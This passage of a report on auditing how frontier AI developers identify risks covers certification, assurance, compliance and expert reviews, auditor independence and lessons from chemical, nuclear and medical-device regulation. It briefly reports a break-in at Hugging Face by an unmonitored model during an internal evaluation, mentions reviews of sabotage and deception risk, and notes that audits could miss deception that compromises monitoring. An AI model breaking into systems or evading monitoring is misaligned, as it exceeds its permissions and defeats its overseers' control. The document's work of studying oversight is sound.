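ISO/IEC 42006 reduces the risk of misunderstanding by requiring a certificate to identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, and to state that it doesn't authorise anyone to label a product, process or service. A developer can therefore advertise that its AI management system is certified, but it can't put a certification mark on a model.

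### Assurance engagements

Accountants use a more general kind of examination, called an assurance engagement. A company makes a claim, an independent practitioner tests it against criteria, and other people rely on the practitioner's written conclusion. The best-known example is the audit of a company's accounts, but the claim can be about other things, such as carbon emissions. A developer might claim that during 2026 it tested every model covered by its safety framework before release.

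The practitioner offers one of two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, she mostly asks questions and looks for figures that don't fit together, and reports that nothing she found suggests the claim is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, she also tests the company's controls and checks more of the underlying records. She can then give the opinion that the claim is correct in all material respects. An error is material if it could change a decision by someone who relies on the claim.

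Before accepting the work, she has to decide whether the criteria are suitable. The international standard for engagements other than audits of accounts, ISAE 3000, lists five characteristics of suitable criteria. Suppose a catering company wants assurance on its claim that a school kitchen protects children with allergies:

- **Relevance.** The criteria lead to information that helps readers make a decision. How the kitchen stores peanuts is relevant to a parent deciding whether her child can eat there, and the price of lunch isn't.
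- **Completeness.** The criteria don't leave out anything that could reasonably affect the decision. Criteria that cover ingredients and ignore shared equipment would miss the frying oil.
- **Reliability.** Different practitioners who use the criteria in similar circumstances reach reasonably consistent results. "Staff take care with allergens" fails, while "food containing peanuts has its own fryer" passes.
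- **Neutrality.** The criteria are free from bias. The catering company can't choose only the ones it already meets.
- **Understandability.** Readers can understand the resulting information. Parents would learn little from a conclusion that the kitchen complies with "procedure K-14, revision 3".

A company can write its own criteria as long as they are suitable and readers can see them. If they aren't suitable, the practitioner should normally turn down the work. Certification auditors, by contrast, take ISO/IEC 42001 as it is. If a developer asked an accountant for an opinion on whether it had "identified its risks", she would first have to check whether the framework or standard behind that claim gave her suitable criteria.

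Completeness is the characteristic that matters most for risk identification, because judging it means looking for what the criteria leave out. An accountant would probably need a specialist's help to do this.

The accounting model has well-known failures too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites Enron and Wirecard, where auditors failed to stop large frauds, and a lasting "expectations gap" between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors undertake to do. People tend to believe that an audit rules out fraud, which is more than auditors promise. The same misunderstanding seems likely with AI, especially if a developer announces an audit in a press release without stating the level of assurance.

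### Compliance reviews

In a compliance review, an outsider compares what a developer did with what it promised in its framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks. A developer that promises a yearly risk workshop and holds it has complied, even if the workshop produces nothing useful.

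The evidence comes in four tiers. To find out whether OpenAI halted work on Astra until it had specified the safeguards its framework requires, for example, a reviewer could use all four:

- **Structural sources** show how the company intends to govern itself. Organisation charts and board minutes could show who had the authority to halt the work and whether the board discussed it.
- **Procedural sources** show how it puts its policies into practice. Internal reports and approval emails could give the date when OpenAI settled on the safeguards.
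- **Operational sources** show what staff do from day to day. Interviews and message threads could reveal whether the teams had stopped, or had carried on under another project name.
- **Technical sources** come from the models and the systems that run them. Logs could show which training jobs ran and when.

The logs would be the best evidence of whether anyone obeyed OpenAI's rule, but they are also among the most sensitive items on the list. A developer that wanted a cheap and discreet review would offer the charts and minutes instead, which would show a reviewer that the rule existed but very little about whether it was followed.

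The reviewer also has to turn the framework into items that can be checked. Grading each promise directly takes little work and is easy to follow, but different reviewers may interpret a vague promise differently. Homewood and colleagues suggest translating promises into controls instead. If the developer promises that a safety case will stay accurate after release, the controls might include having two named people monitor the safety case, reviewing the threat models every quarter, and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random sample of controls and records whether each is in place.

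Controls make the answers more consistent, but the developer, or a firm it hires, writes them. If the controls are easy, the developer can pass all of them with a safety case that is badly out of date. A reviewer should therefore check whether meeting the controls would fulfil the framework's commitments before checking whether the developer meets them.

Auditors can also grade how mature each process is on a five-level scale. Suppose a developer has promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous thresholds. At the lowest level, it makes few forecasts or none. At the third level, which is often the target, it has a fully described process, follows it consistently and uses the forecasts in its decisions. The scale suits promises that a developer can keep to varying degrees, but Homewood and colleagues warn that it may overemphasise processes when the company only needs to fix one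 thing.

The paper compares six kinds of reviewer, and none has all the necessary skills. The four largest accounting firms know how to conduct reviews and handle confidential information but have little experience of frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR understand the models but had never carried out a compliance review when the paper appeared. Law firms are good at interviews and can sometimes protect what they learn through legal privilege, which benefits the developer but may prevent others from reading the findings. A combination, such as an accounting firm working with an evaluation organisation, would cover most of the gaps but cost more.

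The paper describes a range of possible reviews. In the most basic, a Big Four firm looks at structural sources and grades the framework as written, and the developer publicly acknowledges the review. In the most thorough, a Big Four firm and specialists conduct a review every year, using all four tiers of evidence and a detailed set of controls. The developer publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. After either review, a developer could truthfully announce that an independent firm had reviewed its compliance. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had both committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

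Staff may also hold back because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. If their pay depends on the company's value, they also lose money when a review delays a release. Anonymous reporting and private interviews help, as does telling staff exactly what they may share.

### Expert reviews

Only an expert reviewer directly assesses whether a developer has understood the risk. She can draw on her own knowledge as well as the developer's documents, so an expert review is the most likely of the four to reveal a missing threat scenario.

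Under its policy, Anthropic plans to have at least one outside party that is "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested" review its Risk Reports for models that reach its threshold for automated research. Reviewers receive a version with few or no redactions. Since version 3.2 of the policy (29 April 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review and approve the choice of reviewer, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). This is a useful protection because the executives who want to release a model no longer alone decide who examines the case for releasing it.

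"Candid" and "disinterested" are harder to check than "experienced". A reviewer who hopes to test Anthropic's next model has an interest in staying on good terms with the company, even if it pays her nothing. An auditor checking compliance with the policy could confirm that a review took place, but would have to judge whether the reviewer met the description.

METR has already reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The review covered the company's method, its evaluation results, its deployment of the models and its description of its safeguards. In a separate analysis, METR used an unredacted version of a safety document, so it could comment publicly on whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. Even this limited check is valuable, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has redacted an embarrassing result or instructions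 for making a pathogen.

OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model that people can download. These reviewers saw earlier drafts, which focused on how someone might retrain the model to make it more dangerous. In its analysis of GPT-5.1 Codex-Max, METR also considered how capable OpenAI's future models might become, using private information from OpenAI about its plans. This is sensible because developers release new models so often that a review of the current one soon goes out of date.

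Brundage and colleagues found that most outside testing was still much narrower at the end of 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They concentrated on what a model could do and paid little attention to how the company made decisions. Neither developers nor evaluators usually published substantial threat models, so readers could not tell whether a model that passed a test had been given the right one.

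Expert review relies too heavily on the individual expert. Two biologists may disagree about which step in making a pathogen is the hardest and reach opposite conclusions from the same results. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and standards for success before they see any results. This would stop either biologist from changing her standard afterwards to suit the results, though it wouldn't make the two agree.

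### AVERI's four levels

Readers need a way to tell a two-week test from a two-year investigation, since a developer may call both an audit. Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, and the paper he led proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be, not how safe the developer is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

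| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with the option of switching off safety filters; a few internal documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of training logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
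| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, and inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

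Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's work on the sabotage report among the earliest first-level audits. METR employees are among the paper's many co-authors, and several other co-authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits. In January 2026, they considered the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. They roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for the first level, $1 million or more for the second, and several million dollars a year for the upper two.

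The levels also differ in how much of the company they cover. An audit can draw a wrong conclusion about the company from correct findings about one model, a mistake the paper calls an abstraction error. The developer may have a riskier model that only its staff use, or it may change a filter after the audit ends. Components that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, and a company may protect its product well but poorly protect its model weights, the files that make up the model.

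The break-in at Hugging Face, by an unmonitored model in an internal evaluation, shows how this could happen. An auditor at the first level, examining one of OpenAI's public products, would have had no reason to look at that evaluation. At the second level, she might have learned about the missing monitoring from interviews or records, if her sample had included the evaluation. At the third level, she would have had the authority and time to look at every test environment, and it would have been fair to criticise her for not finding the missing monitoring.

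Brundage and colleagues also want each audit conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when one of those conditions changes.

### What developers have to accept

The European code of practice requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluations, including after release, to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, and Meta was among the companies that hadn't signed when *Frontier AI Auditing* appeared in January 2026. The exception for a lack of assessors is realistic, but it gives reluctant developers less reason to help train or pay for more of them.

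President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. How much the auditor adds will depend on the kind of examination the companies commission. For example, a company could have a firm check its management system every year without ever letting an outsider question its list of risks.

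The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large online platforms to undergo independent compliance audits, some of which the Big Four accounting firms carry out. A legal duty like this at least prevents a company from cancelling the audit when it expects a bad result.

### Who pays the auditor

Developers and philanthropists pay for most outside assessment of frontier AI. If the developer pays, the auditor may soften her findings to keep the client. Brundage and colleagues argue that this incentive turned some financial auditing into "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis. Making the fee independent of the result doesn't remove the incentive, because she may still want next year's contract.

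Homewood and colleagues point out that companies usually want auditors with a good reputation, so auditors have a reason to protect theirs. This probably discourages the worst behaviour. But Enron and Wirecard had prominent auditors, so reputation is a weak protection when one client provides a large share of an auditor's income.

Other professions limit how much of a firm's income can come from a single client, typically to 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Auditors of frontier AI would find such a limit hard to meet because there are so few developers. A firm that audited only five developers, for equal fees, would get 20% of its income from each. It could take on other kinds of client, or the limit could be raised for AI, though a higher limit would be a weaker safeguard.

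Insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the whole industry could pay for audits instead of the developer. Insurers look promising because they lose money if an auditor tells them a dangerous company is safe. However, they care about losses they would have to cover, so a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt them might not affect their calculations much. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these options, since there is little evidence on how well any of them works, but they say that at their third level the money must come from someone other than the developer.

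### Who selects the auditor and who may publish

A developer that selects its own auditor can look for a lenient one. It can also influence an auditor it doesn't pay, who needs its permission to test the next model. Standard contract terms would help by fixing the access and independence that every auditor gets, so that a developer couldn't look for an auditor who would accept less. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, AVERI and other organisations set up in December 2025, recommends such terms. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to inspect auditors and, if necessary, withdraw their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can discipline the auditors of listed American companies.

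Whether to publish assessments is a harder problem, because both sides have a good argument. Most assessments are done under confidential contracts, and developers sometimes don't even name the assessor. Secrecy can improve a review, since staff may speak more openly if their mistakes won't appear in the news. It also protects details that would help an attacker. Developers have some reason to fear leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020.

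But the public has no reason to trust a review that nobody outside the company can read. A reasonable compromise is for the board, and sometimes a regulator, to receive the full report while the public gets a shorter version with the scope, the level of assurance and the main conclusions. The auditor should decide whether that version is fair. The developer could correct factual errors and have its objections recorded, but couldn't remove a finding just because it disliked it. METR's comments on Anthropic's redactions are a small step in this direction.

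### Too few auditors

Even a developer that wanted a thorough audit might struggle to get one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Brundage and colleagues think the profession could probably cover the lower assurance levels fairly broadly by drawing on people from related fields, but couldn't immediately provide the highest level to every developer.

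The shortage also makes independence harder. Many who understand frontier models best have worked for a developer and still own shares in it. Excluding them all might leave too few experts, so Brundage and colleagues would bar only the lead auditor from holding shares in the company under audit and require other team members to disclose theirs. Someone who had recently left a developer could still advise on a narrow technical question, such as whether a test had drawn out a model's full ability, but the lead auditor would remain responsible for the conclusion.

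## How other industries regulate the choice of method

Inspectors and auditors have checked hazard analyses in older industries for decades. The rules differ in how much choice a company has over its method. Medical device makers can use any technique. US chemical plants have to pick one from a list or use an equivalent. Nuclear operators follow detailed technical requirements for one kind of analysis.

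### Medical devices

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, gives manufacturers about as much freedom as ISO/IEC 42001 gives AI developers. It prescribes no technique for finding hazards and sets no acceptable level of risk. A companion guide describes techniques such as FMEA and fault trees, but manufacturers don't have to follow it.

Outside bodies still audit this work routinely. In the European Union, all but the lowest-risk medical devices need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has judged competent. The notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

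These auditors have more to check against because ISO 14971 specifies what the manufacturer must consider and record. The manufacturer writes down what the device is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it. It then identifies the known and foreseeable hazards in normal use and when something fails. For each hazard, a reader must be able to follow the records from the analysis to the safeguard and the check that the safeguard works.

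One hazard of a pump that delivers a painkiller into a patient's vein is an overdose, which could happen if a nurse types 50 instead of 5.0. The manufacturer might make the pump require confirmation above a certain dose, then test whether nurses notice the prompt or just press "yes". An auditor can choose this hazard and ask for the records of its possible cause, the confirmation step and the test.

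An auditor can also look for hazards outside the manufacturer's file. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes reports of device faults and injuries. If several describe pumps whose batteries ran out while a patient was moving between wards, a manufacturer can hardly claim that a flat battery was unforeseeable. The standard also requires manufacturers to collect information after a device goes on sale and check it for hazards they missed. So even though manufacturers can choose their own technique, an auditor can fault them for omitting a hazard, provided that somebody has already recorded it.

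### Chemical plants

The US process safety rule dates from 1992 and applies to plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 100 pounds of phosgene. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR) lists six acceptable ways to analyse the hazards: what-if questions, a checklist, a combination of the two, HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees. An employer can also use "an appropriate equivalent methodology", so a plant could argue for using STPA.

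The list is a small part of the rule, and some of the other requirements are probably more useful to an auditor. Before the analysis starts, the employer has to compile information on the chemicals, the equipment, the safe limits for variables such as temperature and pressure, and what happens outside those limits. The team must include someone with experience of that process and someone who knows the chosen technique. The analysis has to cover earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic, the failure of safeguards, the location of the plant and human factors. The employer must then address the team's recommendations, document what it did, and have a qualified team update the analysis at least every five years.

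An auditor could therefore fault a plant because nobody on the team had worked on the process, or because a recommendation from 2023 was still unanswered. The auditor could also object to the technique, which must suit the process. The non-binding guidance attached to the rule says that a checklist works well for a stable process but may miss recent changes. The analysis must also "identify, evaluate, and control" the hazards. If a team had followed every step, an auditor would need to find a hazard it had missed in order to fault it under this requirement.

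The rule is weaker on independence. Employers must check their own compliance every three years with at least one person who knows the process, but that person can be an employee. The rule is stricter on access to information than anything AI developers have accepted. Employers must give the people who analyse hazards, investigate incidents or audit compliance all the information they need, including trade secrets, but can require them to sign a confidentiality agreement.

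### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators go furthest in specifying the analysis. In the United States, operators of newly licensed reactors must have a probabilistic risk assessment and keep it up to date. Operators of older plants generally need one to justify a licence change on the grounds that it adds little risk. Under the regulator's guidance, the added risk is very small if the annual chance of core damage rises by less than one in a million.

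The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society publish a joint standard for these assessments, with hundreds of requirements. Most of the requirements specify what the analysis must include but leave the exact technique open. For example, to find events that could start an accident, analysts go through the plant's systems one by one, look at what has happened there and at similar plants, and normally interview staff to check whether any events were missed. Independent engineers then check the assessment against each requirement and record any shortcomings.

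This lets a reviewer criticise the search itself. She can point out that nobody examined the cooling-water system or spoke to the maintenance crew, even if she doesn't know which event is missing.

| | Medical devices | US chemical plants | US nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technique** | Free choice | Six named techniques or an appropriate equivalent | Probabilistic risk assessment, with detailed requirements |
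| **Company's main freedom** | Technique and level of acceptable risk | Which technique suits the process | How to meet many of the requirements |
| **What an auditor can fault** | A foreseeable hazard with no entry; a safeguard nobody tested | An unsuitable technique, an unqualified team, a missing subject, an overdue update | A skipped step in the search, poor data, an unjustified assumption |
| **What remains hard to fault** | A hazard with no precedent | A hazard that a qualified team missed | An event that the whole industry has overlooked |

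### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

One way to test whether naming a technique makes results repeatable is to have two competent teams use it on the same plant and see whether they reach much the same answer. The best-known European comparison, the ASSURANCE project (1998 to 2001), was a slightly different test because the teams chose their own methods. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven experienced teams from six European countries analysed the same ammonia storage site, which had one refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes and ten smaller pressurised ones. All the teams received the same documents and could visit the site and question its staff.

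The teams looked for hazards with HAZOP, SWIFT, checklists and methods resembling fault trees, usually in combination. Their lists of scenarios differed substantially in detail, but every team found the most important hazards. This is encouraging for risk identification, although all seven teams already knew what an ammonia accident looks like.

The teams disagreed much more about likelihood. Six of them estimated how often each of 11 agreed accident scenarios would happen. For a break in the connection between a delivery truck and its unloading arm, the highest estimate was about once in 270 years and the lowest about once in 6.7 million years.

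Some of the disagreement came from misunderstandings. The teams had assumed different pipe lengths and different numbers of deliveries, so the organisers fixed these and asked for new estimates. For one large pipe, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrank from 20,000-fold to sixfold. Lauridsen and colleagues say that most of the remaining gaps were between tenfold and a hundredfold, but their table has several larger ones. For the rupture of a truck's tank, the gap grew from about 150-fold to more than 3,000-fold, mainly because one team greatly raised its estimate.

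The teams' estimates for the truck connection still differed by a factor of 14,000. The team with the highest estimate had split the accident into four causes: a broken arm, a truck that moves by accident, a faulty flange and a badly made connection. It found failure data only for the first and had to guess the other three, which made up most of its total. Including more causes may well have made its analysis more complete, but it also moved its result much further from the other teams' results.

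The teams also interpreted the wording differently. Some took the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that only part of the roof would break. For the rupture of a pressurised tank, estimates of the distance at which the gas could still kill ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres, so a town planner could have reached very different decisions depending on which team she hired.

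The six teams did largely agree on which accidents were the most and least likely. All six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely. The seventh team, which counted the safeguards that would have to fail and gave no probabilities, ranked it among the most likely. A ranking may therefore be more reliable than the figures it is based on, but only among teams that assess likelihood in the same way.

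### The same method twice

Later studies come closer to testing a single method. In *Benchmark risk analysis models* (Ale, Golbach and colleagues, 2002), users of five sets of risk analysis tools assessed an imaginary Dutch plant and were told to follow the same official guidelines. All of them deviated somewhere, because of their software, for convenience or on principle, but their results still fell largely within a factor of ten of each other. That spread isn't directly comparable with the one in ASSURANCE, which used a different plant, but within this study the results differed least for events that the guidelines covered well. Ale and colleagues didn't expect the authorities to notice when a consultant departed from the guidelines.

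FMEA, one of the techniques named in the US chemical rule, can also produce quite different scores depending on who does the scoring. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a facilitator at a British radiotherapy centre listed 34 ways in which lung treatment could go wrong and asked colleagues to score them separately. For half of the 34, the scores for severity, frequency or difficulty of detection differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale. When the staff met to agree on final scores, they also removed two entries from the list and added four. The meeting improved the list as well as the scores, so an auditor could reasonably ask whether such a meeting took place.

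Two organizations can assess the same risks differently without either making a mistake. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, two institutions ranked the failures of a radiation treatment differently, often because they delivered the treatment differently. An auditor should likewise expect different results from two AI developers that assess the same hazard if one has much better monitoring.

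Different methods can also lead to similar answers. *An international comparison of four quantitative risk assessment approaches* (Gooijer, Cornil and Lenoble, 2011) compared how experts from Britain, France, the Netherlands and the Walloon region of Belgium assessed an imaginary gas storage plant. The national methods differed greatly in how they calculated risk and even in which kinds of harm they counted, but they produced similar safety distances. INERIS, a French institute for industrial risk, and its Dutch counterpart also found considerable similarity in the results for an imaginary fuel depot. Both were standard installations with well-understood fires and explosions, so the national methods may have been based on the same experience.

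### When the Netherlands prescribed one method

The Dutch government decided in 2006 to require a single method for planning decisions around hazardous sites. Dutch law bans new homes wherever the yearly chance of an accident killing a person at that spot is more than one in a million, so a small change in a calculation could cost a landowner a lot of money. The government issued a detailed manual and, from 2008, made one software package, SAFETI-NL, compulsory. Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues (2013) describe the first five years in *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method*. They work at RIVM, the public institute that runs the method, so their criticisms of it are more convincing than their praise.

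Calculations became much more uniform, and inspectors could check them. A company submits its input files with its report, and the inspector can run them in the same software. Inspectors sometimes found that figures in the report didn't match the input files, usually because someone had copied them wrongly. They could hardly have caught these mismatches if every consultant had used a different program.

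But the quality of the work varied widely. A consultancy could get a licence for the software if one employee took a four-day course. By 2010 about 190 organisations had a licence, but the country needed only about 250 assessments a year, so most users had little practice. Some filled in the calculation mechanically and kept the default values, even where the plant's own pipework mattered.

The method also became outdated. The accident frequencies in the manual came mostly from data collections made in the 1980s, and some of the original data dated from the 1960s. New models could affect land values, so updating the software became a legal and financial matter. A company could propose a better model for its own site, but only two companies tried in five years. Uijt de Haag and colleagues also found that the method didn't always cover new technologies adequately, because people stayed as close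 as possible to what the manual prescribed. This would be a serious drawback for AI, where almost all the technology is new.

A prescribed method can give consistent results that are still wrong. *Risk assessment of a liquid storage terminal* (Silva, Lima and colleagues, 2025) repeated a Dutch assessment of an imaginary fuel depot with a newer version of the same software family. The depot was the same, but the one-in-a-million risk line around the largest tank moved from about 160 metres to about 250 metres. A house 200 metres from the tank would have been on the safe side of the line under the old version but not the new one.

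### Whether certified companies are safer

Studies of workplace safety offer some evidence on what a management-system standard achieves by itself. OHSAS 18001, which ISO 45001 has since replaced, required companies to have procedures for managing health and safety but set no maximum number of injuries. It is therefore a fair comparison for ISO/IEC 42001, with the advantage that researchers can count injuries to measure its effect.

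*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examined whether OHSAS 18001 certification was associated with better safety. An earlier version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, describes the data as records from some of the world's largest certification companies, matched with detailed US government injury figures. According to BSI's *Do Management Systems Really Improve Health and Safety Performance?*, companies that adopted the standard did 20% better, but BSI sells such certificates and so has a reason to emphasise a good result.

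Researchers also have to separate the effect of certification from existing differences between the companies that apply for it and those that don't. Suppose certified factories have four injuries a year per 100 workers and the rest have five. If the certified factories already had four before they applied, certification didn't reduce their injuries. This may not matter to a customer choosing a supplier, because the certified factory is safer either way. It should matter a lot to a regulator deciding whether to make certification compulsory, because the requirement would affect the factories that didn't volunteer.

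Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, compared 211 certified US manufacturers with how they could have been expected to perform without certification. Safety, sales growth, productivity and profits all improved after certification. The gains were larger at companies with complex operations, where a problem in one part quickly affects another. Results elsewhere have been less favourable. Among six companies in Iran, injuries were no lower in years when a company was certified, and only one of the three certified companies improved after certification. Six companies are too few to settle much, but the results suggest that certification doesn't always improve safety.

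Environmental standards raise the same doubts. ISO 14001 requires a company to manage its effects on the environment but does not limit its emissions. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash consider a broader group of policies meant to improve how companies manage pollution. They conclude that such policies can produce good results, but that the results are probably too small or too unreliable for society to depend on the policies as its main form of environmental protection.

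None of this transfers directly to catastrophic risks from AI. Factory managers learn from minor injuries, such as sprained wrists and small burns, and researchers can see whether there are fewer of them the next year. If a certificate lowered the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%, most developers would have no catastrophe either way, so nobody could tell from the outcomes whether the certificate had helped.

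### When to require a plan

Regulators can intervene at different points. For example, a school kitchen could face three kinds of rule about peanuts. A technology rule might require a separate fryer, and a performance rule might limit the peanut residue in every portion. The third kind might require the kitchen to analyse how peanuts could reach an allergic child, write a plan to prevent this, and follow it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, call this third kind management-based regulation and study examples from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection.

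In their account, requiring a plan makes most sense when the regulator can't easily measure the result and the companies differ too much for one technology to suit them all. Kitchens vary and nobody can test every portion of chips, so it makes sense to have the people who know the kitchen work out its hazards. If inspectors could cheaply test every portion, they could set a limit and let each kitchen decide how to meet it. If all kitchens were identical, they could require the fryer. Requiring a plan also lets companies choose more cost-effective ways to reach the intended result, as Coglianese and Starobin (2020) note in *Management-Based Regulation*.

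Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. A regulator can't observe the chance of a catastrophe, and a developer that offers its model for download needs different safeguards from one that keeps it on its own servers. This is a good argument for letting developers choose some of their methods.

Coglianese and Lazer find that this kind of regulation involves government more closely in companies' work than other kinds do, partly because people disagree about what good management is. An inspector can measure a fryer or test for peanut residue, but to judge a plan she needs to understand the kitchen nearly as well as the cooks do. The chemical rule reduces this problem by specifying who must be on the team and what they must consider. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves more to the auditor's judgment.

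### What AI developers lack

Chemical analysts have decades of records on broken pipes, and they still disagreed by a factor of thousands about one truck connection. AI developers have far fewer records. An auditor can use public reports on medical devices to show that a hazard was foreseeable, but the only equivalent for AI is a set of incomplete incident databases. An auditor could now also cite the break-ins of 2026 as a precedent, but only because the companies involved and the outside investigators published accounts of them.

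The older methods depend on a bounded design with a defined use, which a general-purpose model lacks. AI also changes faster. Five years is a reasonable interval for a fertiliser plant whose process stays much the same, but an AI developer may release several generations of models in that time.

Auditors in the other industries have usually seen many similar plants or devices. Auditors of frontier AI are scarce and have only a handful of developers to compare. A prescribed method wouldn't solve this quickly, and the Dutch experience suggests it could even attract people who can run the software but can't judge the result.

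Parts of the chemical rule would be easy for AI developers to copy, because they require neither accident statistics nor a full understanding of the model. Before a plant changes its equipment or procedures, the employer must consider how the change affects safety and who has to authorise it. Before starting up a new or significantly modified process, the employer must confirm that the equipment matches the design. The employer must also begin investigating any incident that caused or could have caused a catastrophic release within 48 hours. An AI developer could apply the same requirements to a new test environment, and an auditor could check the dates, the signatures and whether anyone had tested the environment's internet connection.

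## Whether free choice of method defeats an audit

Suppose the developer whose two employees spent an afternoon copying competitors' risk headings applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A sceptic could argue that the auditor has no way to fail it:

1. The standard lets a developer design its own process for identifying risks.
2. An auditor can record a failure only against a stated requirement.
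3. Almost any process meets the stated requirements.
4. So an auditor can't find that a developer's process is inadequate.
5. So a certificate is poor evidence that the developer found the right risks.

The first two statements are true of ISO/IEC 42001, but they prove less than they seem to. The claim that almost any process is good enough is slightly exaggerated.

### Free choice alone isn't enough

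Free choice of method doesn't defeat an audit by itself. ISO 14971 gives medical device makers much the same freedom, and auditors can still fault them for leaving out a foreseeable hazard.

The sceptic can fairly reply that those auditors rely on a product with a defined purpose and years of public fault reports, both of which frontier AI mostly lacks. But that would make vague requirements and missing records the problem, rather than free choice of method. Requiring every developer to use HAZOP wouldn't fix that, because two employees can also fill in a HAZOP worksheet badly in an afternoon.

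### A declared method gives the auditor something to test

The developer writes some of the stated requirements itself. Suppose its procedure calls for a quarterly workshop with two outside biologists, and the auditor finds that it held only one all year. She can record a failure, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires assessments at planned intervals and this developer planned four. If the developer also made this promise in its published safety framework, California's attorney general could sue.

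But the developer decides what to declare. A promise to discuss risks once a year is as easy to audit as a promise to hold four workshops, and much easier to keep. A developer can also make a strong promise and weaken it later. In December 2023, the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promised a dedicated workstream for "unknown unknowns". An auditor could have asked who worked on it and what they had found. The nearest equivalent in the April 2025 version is a promise to review the main list of risks "periodically or when we learn significant new information", which gives an auditor much less to ask about.

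California's SB 53 makes this kind of weakening visible, and OpenAI promises to assess at least once a year whether its Frontier Governance Framework is still adequate. But an auditor who starts after a framework has changed has to test the developer against the new wording.

### Judging whether a process is good enough

An auditor doesn't have to accept every process that a developer writes down. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a process designed so that repeated assessments can give consistent, valid and comparable results. It also requires competent staff and an assessment of foreseeable misuse. The auditor could cite all three requirements to challenge the copied list.

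Suppose the developer's model controls laboratory robots and none of its competitors' models do. The auditor asks why the two employees expected other companies' headings to fit their model, and they have no answer. She has a good case that the process wasn't designed to give valid results. If the employees also have no training in risk assessment, she can cite the requirement on competence.

Now suppose the model is an ordinary chatbot. The copied headings would probably include biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and manipulation, which is a fairly good list. The employees can say they compared their model with similar ones, as ISO's guidance recommends. Some auditors would accept this and others wouldn't, so the criterion isn't precise enough to be suitable. An auditor with little experience of frontier AI may also not notice what is missing.

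An auditor can therefore fail a developer that ignored its own procedure, used unqualified staff or overlooked a misuse that its competitors have already described, so the sceptic's fourth statement is too strong. The statement about the certificate is mostly right, because a developer that spent a month with biologists gets the same certificate as one that barely passed.

### Three questions an audit can answer

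The chatbot developer used a poor process and got a decent list. The opposite can happen too, when a good team follows a good method and misses something that nobody could have foreseen. "Did the developer identify its risks properly?" therefore combines three questions, and an auditor can answer some of them much better than others:

| Question | How the auditor can find out | How far she can answer |
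|---|---|---|
| Did the developer follow its process? | Compare the written procedure with dates, attendance lists, worksheets and interviews | Almost fully, if the procedure is specific and the records are honest |
| Was the method fit for its purpose? | Ask why the developer chose it, what it tends to miss, and whether it would have found known incidents | Partly; she can rule out clearly unsuitable methods, but experts may disagree about the rest |
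| Is the list complete? | Look for a missing risk in incident reports, other lists and the work of a second team | Only in one direction; she can show that the list is incomplete, never that it is complete |

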